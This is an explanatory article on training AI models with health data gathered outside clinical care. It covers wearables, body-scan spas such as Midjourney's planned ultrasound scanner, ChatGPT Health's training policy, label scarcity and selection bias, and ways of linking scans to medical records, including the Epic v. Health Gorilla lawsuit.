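# Training AI on medical data collected outside clinical care: consent, privacy and purpose limits

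## What medical data outside clinical care are, and who collects them

Medical data collected outside clinical care, or consumer health data for short, are facts about a person's body or health that a company gathers from them as a customer rather than a patient. Examples include a heart trace from a watch, a body scan bought at a spa, a saliva sample posted to a genetic testing firm, and a hospital record that someone uploads to a chatbot. Some companies already turn such data into training sets, the collections of examples from which AI models learn. Whether this is lawful depends mainly on who collected the data, what the collector told the person, and where the person lives.

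A model can learn what bodies usually look like from scans or heart traces alone, but to predict illness it normally needs labels as well. A label is the answer attached to one training example, such as "this scan shows a fatty liver". An outcome is what later happened to the person's health, such as a diagnosis, a hospital admission or a death, and outcomes often serve as labels. If someone has a scan in 2028 and a cancer diagnosis in 2031, a developer who knows both can label the scan with the diagnosis and train a model to spot early signs of cancer. Collectors of consumer health data differ a good deal in whether they ever learn these outcomes.

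### The collectors

Makers of watches, rings and headbands collect fairly simple readings. A watch shines light into the skin and calculates the pulse from the light that returns, while a motion sensor tracks steps and sleep. Some models also take a basic electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Headbands with electrodes record the brain's electrical activity. These readings are valuable because they can cover years of one person's life. The maker usually knows little about what the wearer's doctor found unless the wearer enters it.

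Genetic testing firms read a customer's DNA at several hundred thousand positions, and many also send out questionnaires about illnesses, habits and family history. The answers supply labels for training AI on the genetic data. Because relatives share part of their DNA, one customer's sample also carries information about people who never dealt with the firm.

Health apps mostly collect what people enter themselves, such as periods, moods, meals, medicines and symptoms. These entries are incomplete and sometimes wrong, but they can be more intimate than anything in a medical record.

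Chatbots that accept medical records are the newest kind of collector, and they blur the line with clinical care the most because the data may come from a clinic. Under OpenAI's *health privacy policy*, ChatGPT users can connect accounts that hold medical records, laboratory results, prescriptions and vital signs. The company also collects what users write in the health part of the chatbot about their conditions, medications, family history and the care they have looked for, so hospital records and users' own messages can end up in the same place.

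Scan companies sell pictures or measurements of the body to people who mostly feel well. A whole-body MRI, which uses magnets to image the body, costs about $2,000. A DEXA scan, a low-dose X-ray that many customers buy to measure fat and muscle, costs about $50. Both figures come from *Preliminary Thoughts On The Midjourney Scanner*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One scan holds far more detail than a day of watch readings, but most customers have only a few scans, and some have only one.

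### The Midjourney Scanner

In June 2026 Midjourney, an American company known for software that generates images from text, announced a full-body ultrasound scanner and a San Francisco spa to put it in. The planned scanner is a good case for working through the rules, because it has no paying customers yet and most of the important choices are still open.

The customer, in swimwear, stands on a platform that sinks into warm water and lowers them through a ring of sensors. Midjourney describes the ring as half a million tiny elements, each able to act as both a speaker and a microphone. The elements take turns sending ultrasound through the body from every side while the ring records the waves that arrive. The waves change shape where density or stiffness changes, such as at the border between fat and muscle, and a cluster of computers uses these changes to reconstruct an image of each slice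 of the body. The images stack into a 3D map, and AI software then marks out the structures in each slice.

Hot tubs, saunas and cold plunges would surround the scanner. Midjourney calls the scans "a side-effect" of the visit and expects people to barely think about them. Visitors who barely think about the scan are also unlikely to think much about where their data go.

The existing machine is much slower than the one announced. In *On Medical Device Development*, a post from later the same month, Midjourney wrote that a scan takes more than 20 minutes and that the final goal is 60 seconds. Some early coverage reported the 60 seconds as if the machine already achieved it. The announced platform speed of about five centimetres a second would take a 1.7-metre person past the ring in 34 seconds, so that figure also seems to belong to the intended scanner. Each system contains 40 ultrasound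 modules from Butterfly Network, the radiology outlet AuntMinnie reported in *Midjourney unveils planned ultrasound scanner with help from Butterfly*. Lawler (2026), in *Midjourney goes from generating cat images to full-body ultrasound scans*, quoted the chief executive, David Holz, as saying that about a dozen people had been scanned. The published images came from adult volunteers, who kept their heads above the water. They had signed consent forms, and an independent ethics board had approved the study.

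The rest of Midjourney's plans are targets. The company plans to have the scanner ready for release and to open the spa in November 2027, and Holz hopes to have ten scanners there. In 2028 it wants to expand to more cities with a third generation of the hardware. By 2031 it wants more than 50,000 scanners with a total capacity of a billion scans a month, or roughly one scan every two minutes on every machine, running continuously. At 20 minutes a scan, the same fleet could manage only about a tenth of that, so the scale of any future dataset depends heavily on a scan speed that Midjourney has not yet reached. The company also thinks that enough early imaging could avoid 30% of all deaths and half of healthcare costs. HotHardware's *Midjourney Aims To Build A Full Body Scanner To Create Digital Twins* pointed out that no independent evidence supports those figures.

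The first product will report only body composition, meaning how much fat and muscle a person has, where they are, and how they change between visits. Midjourney chose this to get to market sooner. The company says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, replied to a formal enquiry on 4 June 2026. The agency placed the scanner in Class II, the middle of its three device classes, and exempted it from review before sale. The company must still meet some requirements, such as registering the device and reporting injuries. Midjourney notes that the reply is not an approval and applies only while the scanner stays within its stated use. The company expects to need further FDA review for anything beyond body composition, including diagnosis, and plans to submit test results regularly to expand what the scanner may do.

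The exemption depends on what Midjourney offers the scanner for, whatever the images contain. The sample slices run through the upper and lower abdomen, so a scan sold as a map of fat and muscle may also include usable images of the organs there. A developer could analyze those images years later to answer a different question.

### Whether the scans will train a model

Alexander suggests a possible reason to build a pool with half a million sensors when a DEXA scan already measures fat and muscle for about $50, sometimes in a van outside the gym. The project could be a bet on future technology or, better, "an attempt to gather the training data", along with the interest and investment, that would make that future happen. On this account, the spa would bring in large numbers of healthy people, and the company would build up an archive of ultrasound scans that nobody else has. It would then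 train an AI to read such scans better than any radiologist and tell dangerous lumps from harmless ones. That would answer the main medical objection to scanning healthy people, which is that it produces too many false alarms.

This is Alexander's interpretation, and Midjourney has announced no such plan. He does not work in radiology and calls his view speculation. He also sees a risk that AI could improve MRI or ordinary ultrasound just as much, which would make an archive of this particular kind of scan less valuable.

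Still, some of Midjourney's statements fit his reading. The company expects its early launch to bring feedback from hundreds of thousands of people, and "a lot more time and data to help with what comes next". "Data" there could mean a training set, but it could equally mean test results or complaints from users.

Midjourney appears to have published no policy on whether customers' scans will train models. At the launch it promised more detail on its data policies closer to the opening, as Lawler reported, and the Miami Herald remarked that same month that the company had not said who would store the data. In its post on device development, Midjourney wrote that scans belong to the customer, who can get a copy and ask for deletion at any time, and that the data will sit in encrypted systems open only to authorised staff. It expects the first product to fall generally outside HIPAA, the US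 health privacy law, much as a smart scale does. It also promised to remove identifying information from images used in research, demonstrations or blog posts, though "research" may or may not include training a model. The company committed to separate ethics review for future studies whose data are meant for regulators, but training a model on customers' scans need not begin as such a study.

Midjourney's general *Privacy Policy* (2025), which predates the scanner, does not settle the matter either. It covers personal data collected while training the company's algorithms, but it lists biometric information, a category that here includes sleep, health and exercise data, as something Midjourney does not collect. The company revised the policy on 3 September 2026, when the scanner was already public. ConductAtlas, a website that compares old and new versions, shows no changed passage about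 a scanner, a spa or a body scan.

Two of the September edits could still matter later. Midjourney added "products" to the list of things the policy covers, and said it may use personal data for any other purpose it discloses at the time of collection. If the policy does come to govern the spa, a notice on a screen beside the pool might be enough under the company's own terms, though not necessarily under the law, to add model training to the permitted uses.

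Midjourney's record with its existing products gives little indication of what it will do with scans. The *Midjourney Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (December 2025) found that the company had disclosed nothing about whether it trains on data from people's use of its services. That finding concerned image generation, and a failure to disclose is weak evidence even of what a company does now.

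### Scanning through a medical practice

Neko Health, a body-scanning company founded in Sweden, is organised differently in the United States, where two organisations are involved in each scan. A medical practice, Neko Health P.A., runs the clinics and provides all medical services through licensed clinicians. A separate company, Neko Health, Inc., owns the website and apps and handles administration for the practice. The scan examines the heart, blood vessels, metabolism and skin. The clinic may add blood tests, and a licensed provider reviews the results with the customer.

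Neko Health states in the privacy notice for its clinics that HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, does not bind them because they take part in no health insurance plans. State consumer health privacy laws do apply. The presence of a clinician therefore does not by itself bring a scan under HIPAA, though a customer could easily assume it does, since most people would call that customer a patient.

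Neko discloses much more about training than Midjourney does. Its notice for the clinics lists the ways it may use personal information without asking for further consent, including aggregating data "for purposes of training or developing algorithms". Affiliates and contractors may take part in that work. (Neko Health, Inc. has a separate notice for the information it collects directly.) The clinics also hold much of what a developer would want for labels. Their files can include clinical notes, transcripts of consultations and referrals, and they may obtain more from other doctors the customer names and wearables the customer links. These records are far richer than a map of fat and muscle for building a model that predicts illness.

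### The legal vocabulary

European and UK data protection law puts most of its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller is easy to identify if one company runs a spa, owns the scanner and trains the model, but harder to identify in an arrangement like Neko's. If European law governed that arrangement, customers could exercise their rights against whoever decided to train an algorithm, so someone would have to establish whether that was the practice, the administrative company or both together.

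Consent is a person's agreement to a use of their data, and companies ask for it in very different ways. Neko treats using its services as consent to the practices in its notice, while the volunteers in Midjourney's image study signed a consent form first and a separate release for the pictures. Both are called consent, but the law treats them differently from place to place.

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Suppose a woman buys a Midjourney scan in 2028 to see whether her training is adding muscle, and in 2030 the company uses the scan to develop a tumour detector. The company's use is secondary, but it may still be lawful. In Europe and the UK, the rule of purpose limitation decides many such cases. Under this rule, an organisation that collected data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The dispute is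 then over what counts as incompatible and how broadly the company described its purpose at the time of the scan.

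## How scans and sensor readings become a training set

To turn muscle scans from 2028 into a tumour detector in 2030, a company records a signal, cleans it, trains a model on a large amount of it to learn general patterns, and then adapts the model to one prediction with a smaller labelled set. Much the same steps apply to a watch's pulse readings or a headband's brain recordings. Recording, cleaning and general training need little from the customer beyond her readings, but adapting the model also requires facts about her health that the device usually cannot supply. Developers tend to run short of these facts long before they run short of readings.

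### From raw signal to general patterns

Raw sensor output is bulky, so companies often keep only a summary. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Fitbit and Pixel watches reduce the readings from five sensors to 34 numbers a minute, such as heart rate, steps, skin temperature and time in each stage of sleep. Google does not retain the raw readings, which saves battery and storage but loses fine detail, such as how the pulse changes from one beat to the next. A scan company faces a similar choice. If it keeps the sound waves as well as the finished images, it can run old scans through better software years later.

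Cleaning removes impossible values and deals with gaps. Data from a watch left in a drawer can look much like data from a person sitting still, and Apple's health software does not record whether the watch was being worn. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses its own rules for guessing when people had taken their devices off.

The developer can then train a foundation model, meaning a model that learns from large amounts of mostly unlabelled data before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. Google's version, SensorFM, learns by filling in blanks. The software hides parts of a day's readings and the model has to reconstruct them, which it can do well only by learning how heart rate, movement and sleep normally go together. Google trained it on about 2 billion hours of readings, sampling ten weeks from each of 5 million users. (The paper's headline figure is more than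 a trillion minutes, but 2 billion hours is only 120 billion minutes.)

Apple took a different approach in *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), training a model to give similar descriptions to two weeks of data from the same person. This requires no diagnoses, but Apple has to know which weeks came from the same person, so some code has to link each person's records even after names are removed. The data covered 2.5 billion hours from 161,855 people and included 27 measures, such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate. Across 57 health-related tasks, the model did better than a strong comparison model, and on most of them it improved an existing model that uses pulse sensor data directly.

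The two companies got their data under different permissions. Google's 5 million users had agreed that it could use their de-identified data for "research and development of new health and wellness products and services". An ethics board then ruled that the project was exempt as secondary research. Apple's participants had joined a specific research project, the Apple Heart and Movement Study, through an app where they gave informed consent and chose which kinds of data to share. An ethics board had approved that study and its consent form. Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* that the form's wording prevents them from sharing the sensor data. Google's more general permission covered about 30 times as many people.

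Even people who join a named study do not know everything a model will later predict from their data. Apple's study was designed to examine physical activity and heart health. *Wrist Photoplethysmography Predicts Dietary Information* (2025) used the study's pulse readings, together with descriptions of meals, to look for signs of what people had recently eaten.

### Adding the labels

Google got SensorFM's labels from 13,985 people in three separate studies, each with its own ethics approval, rather than from the 5 million users. There were more than 350 unlabelled users for every labelled one. In the study of metabolic and heart health, participants had to fill in questionnaires, wear their device and go to a laboratory for a blood test after fasting for eight hours. Of the 4,416 who enrolled, only 1,655 had complete data.

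Narayanswamy and colleagues then used the labels to train a simple formula on top of SensorFM for each of 35 tasks, including predicting age, insulin resistance and depression scores. They left SensorFM unchanged. It beat models that used hand-designed summaries of the same readings on 34 of the 35 tasks. It also beat models given only basic facts such as age and sex on 24 of the 30 tasks where that comparison made sense.

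That is good evidence that unlabelled readings reduce the number of labels a model needs, but the model still needs some. Only about 35 people in the labelled set for cardiovascular disease reported that diagnosis. Many of the other labels were also self-reported, so the model partly learned to predict what people say about their health.

Once the general model exists, adding another prediction takes fairly little work. Google had AI agents write and test more than 30,000 candidate programs for this last step, and the best improved on the simple formulas for most tasks. A company with such a model can study a new health question by recruiting a new labelled group. The millions of people whose readings trained the general model don't need to do anything, and may never hear about the new use.

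### PhotoScan: body fat from phone photographs

A company that sells body-composition scans could learn a lot from PhotoScan, a Google system that estimates body fat from ordinary phone pictures. Unlike SensorFM, PhotoScan used labels from the start. *Beyond BMI* (Zhou, Charton and colleagues, 2026) began with 35,323 UK Biobank participants who had had both an MRI scan and a DEXA scan. UK Biobank is a British research project that holds health data on about half a million volunteers.

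Google's software traced the outline of the body in each MRI slice, stacked the outlines into a 3D figure, and produced front and side views of it, so nobody in this first group needed to supply a photograph. The team then took a neural network already trained on everyday images and trained it further to predict the DEXA result from these views and the person's sex, height and weight.

For the second stage, Google recruited 677 people and took both phone pictures and DEXA scans of them. It cropped the pictures and turned them grey to resemble the MRI figures, then trained the network further. For people not in the training data, PhotoScan's estimate of body fat differed from the DEXA result by 2.15 percentage points on average. A model given only age, sex, height and weight was off by 3.44 points, and a prototype watch that passes a small current through the body was off by 2.91.

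PhotoScan improved much less at estimating where the body stores fat, which can matter more for disease. Its average error for the ratio of trunk fat to hip and thigh fat was 0.107, compared with 0.111 for the model that used only basic facts.

The team then tested the system on 132 new people and found almost the same error on body fat. The researchers also asked whether the system's measurements helped to predict insulin resistance, a condition in which the body responds poorly to insulin, often years before type 2 diabetes appears. The labels for insulin resistance came from blood tests.

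Zhou and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with insulin resistance than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. With age, sex and body mass index alone, the model reached 69.2%. Adding the PhotoScan measurements raised this to 76.0%, and adding real DEXA measurements instead raised it to 77.3%.

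When the threshold is set so that the model correctly clears 80% of people without insulin resistance, PhotoScan raises the share of cases the model catches from 40% to 62%. About half of the people it flags do not have the condition. Only 32 of the 132 people were insulin resistant, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. Waist and hip measurements taken with a tape measure, combined with the same basic facts, gave much of the same improvement, reaching 73.7%, although that gain was not statistically significant.

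The 132 participants gave written consent for research use of their de-identified data, and ethics boards approved both studies for which Google recruited people. In August, *Seeing beyond BMI* (Zhou and Metwally, 2026) still described the system as a research prototype.

Hospital scans can serve the same purpose as UK Biobank's MRIs did here. *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* (2026) describes how an American team extracted the skin surface from 23,479 abdominal CT scans of 18,701 patients and trained a model to estimate internal fat and the risk of several diseases from that surface alone. The team has also built a phone prototype, but the FDA has not cleared it, and the team has not yet compared it with CT in the same patients.

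A company may not need to get most of its labels from its own customers. Midjourney could probably teach its software to measure fat by giving a few hundred volunteers both an ultrasound scan and a DEXA scan. Teaching it to detect tumours would be harder. PhotoScan could use MRI data because a body's outline looks much the same in an MRI as in a photograph, but a small tumour may look very different in a new kind of ultrasound than in an MRI. Midjourney would still need scans from its own machine of people who turned out to have cancer.

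### OpenMHC: wearable data for outside researchers

Google and Apple keep their wearable datasets private, which makes their results hard to check. OpenMHC is an attempt to fix that, using data from My Heart Counts, an iPhone study that Stanford University launched in 2015. The dataset contains over 67 million hours of phone and watch data, along with up to 170 facts about each person's health, habits and mood.

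Participants consented in the app and could choose to share their de-identified data with Stanford only ("narrow" sharing) or with qualified researchers anywhere ("broad" sharing). The full collection covers 16,993 people. OpenMHC includes the 11,894 (70%) whose data Stanford may share.

Researchers can download the data for free once they accept Stanford's terms, which allow only non-commercial research. Users may not share the data, try to identify anyone in it or use it in patient care. They may train generative AI on it only if nobody could recover the data from the resulting model. Stanford also removed postcodes and shifted each person's dates by a random number of whole weeks, to make it harder to match a record with a known event such as a hospital admission. A scan company could study OpenMHC's methods, but under these terms it could not build a product on the data.

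Schuetz and colleagues also used the dataset to compare models, which helps test the claims made for foundation models. Their rebuilt version of an earlier Google model did best overall. On medical conditions and disease risk, however, nothing beat a simple formula that used age, sex, body mass index and basic averages of the wearable data. OpenMHC has only 2–3% as many hours of data as Apple's dataset, and half of its participants contributed about a week or less, so this finding doesn't refute Google's results. But it suggests that collecting intimate readings may add little to a medical prediction when a few basic facts already account for most of its accuracy.

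### How many cancers 100,000 scans would contain

Insulin resistance is common, so a study of 132 people could include 32 cases. Cancers are much rarer. Suppose a company scans 100,000 people once and wants to train a model to spot early signs of a cancer with 13 new cases per 100,000 people a year. This is roughly the US rate for pancreatic cancer, according to the National Cancer Institute's SEER registries. The expected number of cases in the first year is

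100,000 × 13/100,000 = 13.

The company learns of a case only if it can connect the customer's scan to a later medical record. If it can do that for 40% of customers, it gets

13 × 0.4 = 5.2,

or about five labels. The 40% is an assumption for the sake of the example, and the real share could be far higher or lower. Chance alone could easily make the five into three or eight, and the company would have to set some of them aside for testing.

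About eight customers in this example develop the cancer without the company finding out, because their records are missing. If the developer treats everyone with no recorded cancer as healthy, more of the cancers in the training set will be labelled wrongly than correctly. It is safer to leave the 60,000 unlinked customers out of this stage, although their scans can still help train the general model.

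After five years, the same customers would yield about 26 linked cases if the rate held steady and nobody dropped out, though a cancer that appears in the fifth year may have left no trace in the original scan. To get 1,000 linked cases within a year, a company would have to scan about 19 million people. Ten scanners in San Francisco could not scan nearly that many, though the billion scans a month that Midjourney hopes for would be more than enough.

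Data from healthy customers is also useful, because training a model requires examples of harmless lumps, and a spa would see many of them. To label a lump harmless with confidence, the company needs to know that it caused no trouble in the following years, so it has to follow healthy customers too.

### Who ends up in the data

Customers also differ from people who don't buy scans. Someone who pays for a scan while feeling well probably has spare money and an interest in health, and may exercise more and smoke less than average. Others may come because of a worrying symptom or a family history of cancer, which would bias the sample toward illness. A company cannot tell from the scans alone which effect is larger.

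UK Biobank gives the best measurements of how large such effects can be, even though it charged participants nothing. It invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records for the population UK Biobank had invited. Only 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, against 9.3% of the census group, although the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average. They were also more likely to own their homes and to have a degree.

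Besides making the volunteers look healthier overall, this selection can change the relationships between facts, which are what a model learns. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. In UK Biobank they were slightly less likely to report it, presumably because older people in poor health tended not to take part. A model trained on the volunteers' data without correcting for this would associate older age with slightly better health. PhotoScan's first training stage used data from the same volunteers, although selection probably affects a measurement of body fat less than a prediction of future illness.

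Paying customers show signs of self-selection too. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* cites earlier findings that some gene variants outside the sex chromosomes differed in frequency between men and women, both in UK Biobank and among customers of the genetic testing firm 23andMe. Such variants should be equally common in both sexes, so genes probably influence who takes part, and do so differently for men and women.

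Each wearable dataset over-represents some groups. Women make up 59% of SensorFM's 5 million users, while men make up 77% of OpenMHC's participants. SensorFM's labelled group is 79% white, compared with 58% of the US population, and only 19 of its 13,985 members were 80 or older. The 132 people in the PhotoScan test most resemble a spa's clientele, because Google required them to be enrolled in a paid lifestyle programme.

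Researchers usually correct this bias by reweighting. They estimate how likely each kind of person was to take part, then weight each participant by the inverse of that probability. If 10% of wealthy people joined and 2% of poor people did, each wealthy participant counts as 10 people and each poor one as 50. Van Alten and colleagues built such weights from variables recorded in both UK Biobank and the census, such as age, education, housing and self-reported health. For the relationships between yes-or-no variables that they could check, the weights removed 87% of the bias on average.

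After reweighting, the 491,268 volunteers carried about as much information as 157,000 people from a representative sample, or 32% of the original number. Information is lost because a few people receive very large weights. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* used a different set of weights, which ranged from 0.02 to 50, so one volunteer could count 2,500 times as much as another. If a company with five cancer labels reweighted its data, the result could depend almost entirely on one or two customers.

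Reweighting also corrects only for traits measured in both the sample and the wider population. The census does not record how much people worry about their health, though that worry may be the main reason some of them buy a scan. A spa that wanted weights as good as UK Biobank's would have to ask its customers about their education, housing, work and ethnicity, and so collect more personal data to correct a bias in the data it already had. Reweighting also cannot make up for people who are missing entirely. If Google counted each of its 19 oldest participants forty times, it would still have data on only those 19 people.

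## How scans are linked to medical records and outcomes

Suppose two customers of a scan company each have a pale spot about a centimetre wide in the liver, and the spots look the same. One is a harmless knot of blood vessels, and the other is a cancer that a hospital will diagnose 18 months later. A model trained on the scans alone cannot learn which is which. The company could pay radiologists to label the spots, but the model would then learn to repeat their opinions, including their mistakes. To do better than the radiologists, the model must be trained on patient outcomes, such as the hospital's later diagnosis.

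A company also needs to know when a customer had cancer. Otherwise, it may treat a scan taken after surgery as showing early signs of the disease, and the model will learn to recognise the effects of surgery.

A company can ask customers about their later health, have them fetch their own records, link a whole group's data to national registers, or use a broker to match coded records. These methods differ a good deal in who has to agree.

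### Asking the customer

The company sends a questionnaire, or asks a question in its app, and attaches the answer to the customer's scan. Only the customer has to agree. The answer comes from the same account as the scan, so the company can easily tell whose it is.

People surveyed about their health forget dates and misunderstand diagnoses, and many don't reply. Illness also affects who replies, which is a bigger problem. Only about 13% of Americans with pancreatic cancer are alive five years after diagnosis, so a company that surveyed its customers every five years would never hear from most of the people whose scans it most wanted. It couldn't tell them apart from healthy customers who had deleted the app.

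### Fetching records with the customer's permission

HIPAA's right of access lets patients see and copy their medical records. A hospital normally has 30 days to comply with a request. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the rules that followed it made access much faster. Makers of certified medical record software must now offer a standard interface that lets patients collect their data with an app of their choice. The interface uses FHIR, a common format for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and similar entries.

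The customer first picks her hospital from a list in the app. The app sends her to the hospital's own sign-in page, so the app never receives her password. The hospital's software then requests her permission for the app to read her records. If she agrees, the software gives the app a digital key for downloading them. The app can usually download newer records until the key expires or she cancels it.

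The customer has to agree to release her records to the app. Federal rules against "information blocking" let the hospital refuse only for certain reasons, such as a genuine security risk, and not merely because it dislikes the company's plans. The customer's agreement at the sign-in page covers only the release of the records to the app. Whether the company may then train a model on them depends on its own terms and on whatever privacy law applies to it.

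These records are often incomplete. A customer who connects her family doctor's records but not those of the hospital that treated her cancer may look healthy. Old entries can also mislead. OpenAI warns in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that a medicine may stay listed after the patient has stopped taking it. Access also expires, and a customer who is very ill or has died won't renew it.

### Medical records in ChatGPT

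ChatGPT uses this route, and OpenAI changed its position on training during 2026. In January, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a limited group of users as a separate space within the chatbot. b.well (2026), which supplies the connection to hospitals, said that users would explicitly authorise access to their records. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in that space.

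Early users of ChatGPT's health feature had more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, so when OpenAI launched the feature more widely in the United States in July, it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation. OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models on the records or the conversations that used them, whatever training setting the user had chosen. Its help page *Health in ChatGPT* repeated that promise in the autumn.

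On 19 November, OpenAI weakened its limits on training with health data. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), it still does not train foundation models on data that come directly from a hospital or from Apple Health. But depending on the user's settings, it may now use conversations that refer to those data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models. OpenAI says the purpose is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant".

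Suppose a user connects her hospital records to ChatGPT and asks why her blood sugar has gone up. The hospital's file stays out of training, but ChatGPT's reply might repeat the result, its date, her diagnosis and her medicines. OpenAI may use that reply unless she turns off model improvement in her settings. Much of the information a developer would want as a label could therefore reach the training set as text. OpenAI does not say in the notice whether the change covers conversations from before 19 November, when the stricter promise applied.

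Users may also start such conversations without meaning to. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records in a reply. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" by default. This probably lets ChatGPT read the records without asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a restaurant and ChatGPT may take their allergies into account. If the user later disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated from them stays in the conversation history until the user deletes those conversations.

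Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at a US advocacy group, had warned of this in January. She argued that only OpenAI's own promises bound the company and that it could change its terms at any time, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026). She was right about the terms but probably overstated the lack of legal limits, since OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that consumer health data laws in Washington and Nevada may cover some of this information.

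### Epic v. Health Gorilla

American clinics can also get a patient's records from each other without the patient signing in. If someone falls ill far from home, an emergency doctor can request the patient's file from their usual hospital through an electronic network. Two national frameworks, TEFCA and Carequality, set the rules for these exchanges. Companies called health information networks must vet clinics before connecting them to the frameworks. Vetting matters, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, because the law largely requires providers to share records with each other. A company that wants records for a purpose other than care therefore has a reason to pose as a clinic.

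In January 2026 Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, and four healthcare organisations sued Health Gorilla, a network for exchanging medical records, and several of its clients in a federal court in California. They allege that the clients obtained nearly 300,000 records by claiming to treat the patients, and then marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join lawsuits.

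According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that one client, RavillaMed, took more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and another 10,000 that October, but sent far fewer back. This imbalance is part of their evidence, because a clinic that was really treating those patients would normally produce records of its own. The plaintiffs also allege that defendants used shell companies and false provider numbers, and added useless documents to the network to make it look as if they were treating people.

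Health Gorilla rejects the allegations. It says it suspended the connections and began an investigation as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns, and that the lawsuit relies on facts it gave Epic voluntarily. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case. The company called the case a governance dispute that belonged in existing contractual processes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. It also accuses Epic of trying to deter competitors. The plaintiffs asked the judge to let the case proceed, according to MLex's *Health Gorilla, others must face US claims over access to health data* (2026).

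GuardDog Telehealth, one of the defendants, admitted in March that it had never provided the care it was set up to provide. Its business was to request medical records, summarise them and pass them to law firms. Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes the court filing, in which GuardDog admits obtaining the records "by asserting a treatment purpose". GuardDog also said it had believed that this was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew.

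Days later, in a joint press release with Health Gorilla, GuardDog's co-owner said almost the opposite of what was in the filing. She said that the patients had signed authorisations and that GuardDog had always told Health Gorilla its services were for treatment, "and they were". The filing is good evidence that someone can obtain records by falsely claiming they are for treatment. But GuardDog's account has changed, so it is weak evidence about what Health Gorilla knew.

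UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, also told patients that Health Gorilla had requested records "under the pretext of providing treatment" (Fierce Healthcare, *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*). UPMC had learned of the problem from Epic, so its notice adds little independent support for the claim.

It is not always clear who requested medical records. Olsen (2026) reported in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that Epic had accused SelfRx, which helps people manage chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records. Epic dropped those claims in June, and SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. GuardDog had already told the court that a data broker, Unit 387, used the identity of GuardDog's predecessor to request records without its knowledge. According to the lawsuit, SelfRx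 was also a customer of Unit 387.

The Sequoia Project's case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, records the dismissal of SelfRx but lists the lawsuit as pending. The court has permanently barred GuardDog from requesting records through either framework. GuardDog must also delete the records it obtained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026). The claims against Health Gorilla and the other remaining defendants continue.

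The buyers Epic describes are lawyers, not AI developers. But the same records would make good labels, and a developer who bought them from a middleman might have no easy way to tell how the middleman got them.

### Joining a research cohort to national records

UK Biobank can follow its half a million volunteers without asking them anything further, because they agreed to let it use their health records when they joined between 2006 and 2010. It sends their identifying details to the National Health Service (NHS) bodies that hold the records, which find the matching entries and return information on hospital admissions, cancers and deaths. UK Biobank then replaces names with codes before it gives approved researchers access.

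The project needed the volunteers' consent and an ethics committee's approval, and the bodies that held the records had to release them. Family doctors' records were especially slow to come because each practice is the data controller for its own patients' records. UK Biobank's 2019 release of these records covered about 230,000 people, or 45% of the volunteers, although all the volunteers had consented.

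Even national records have gaps. A volunteer who moves to Spain and develops cancer there may look healthy in the British data for years. Private treatment can also go unrecorded.

An American scan company would find this route much harder. The United States has no national health service to send a customer list to, so the company would have to apply separately to state cancer registries and the National Death Index. The country also has no equivalent of the NHS number, which identifies almost every patient in England. Congress has blocked federal spending on a national patient number since the late 1990s, so American organisations usually match people by details such as name, birth date and address.

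### Joining datasets through a broker

A broker can link a scan to another record, such as an insurance claim, without the companies that hold them sharing names with each other. Each company runs the broker's software on its own computers. The software puts each person's name, birth date and sex into a standard form, then uses a secret key to turn them into a long code. The same details and key always produce the same code. Each company removes the names and sends the broker its health data with the codes attached, and the broker joins the rows whose codes match.

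Linking the records requires a contract between the two companies and the broker. They often don't ask the patient, because US health privacy law generally lets organisations share de-identified data without permission. She may have seen a line about "partners" when she bought her scan, but she is much less likely to know that someone has linked the scan to her insurance claims.

Small errors can break the link. If a scan company records "Katharine" and an insurer records "Katherine", they will get completely different codes. Brokers reduce this problem by making several codes from different combinations of details, but a woman's records are still harder to match if she changes her surname after marrying. The joined record also contains more information than either original, which can make the person easier to identify even without a name.

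### How likely is a match?

Names and addresses change and different people can share a birthday, so an organisation without a common patient number has to decide how closely two records must match before linking them. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The method uses two probabilities for each field, such as birth date. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It falls below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

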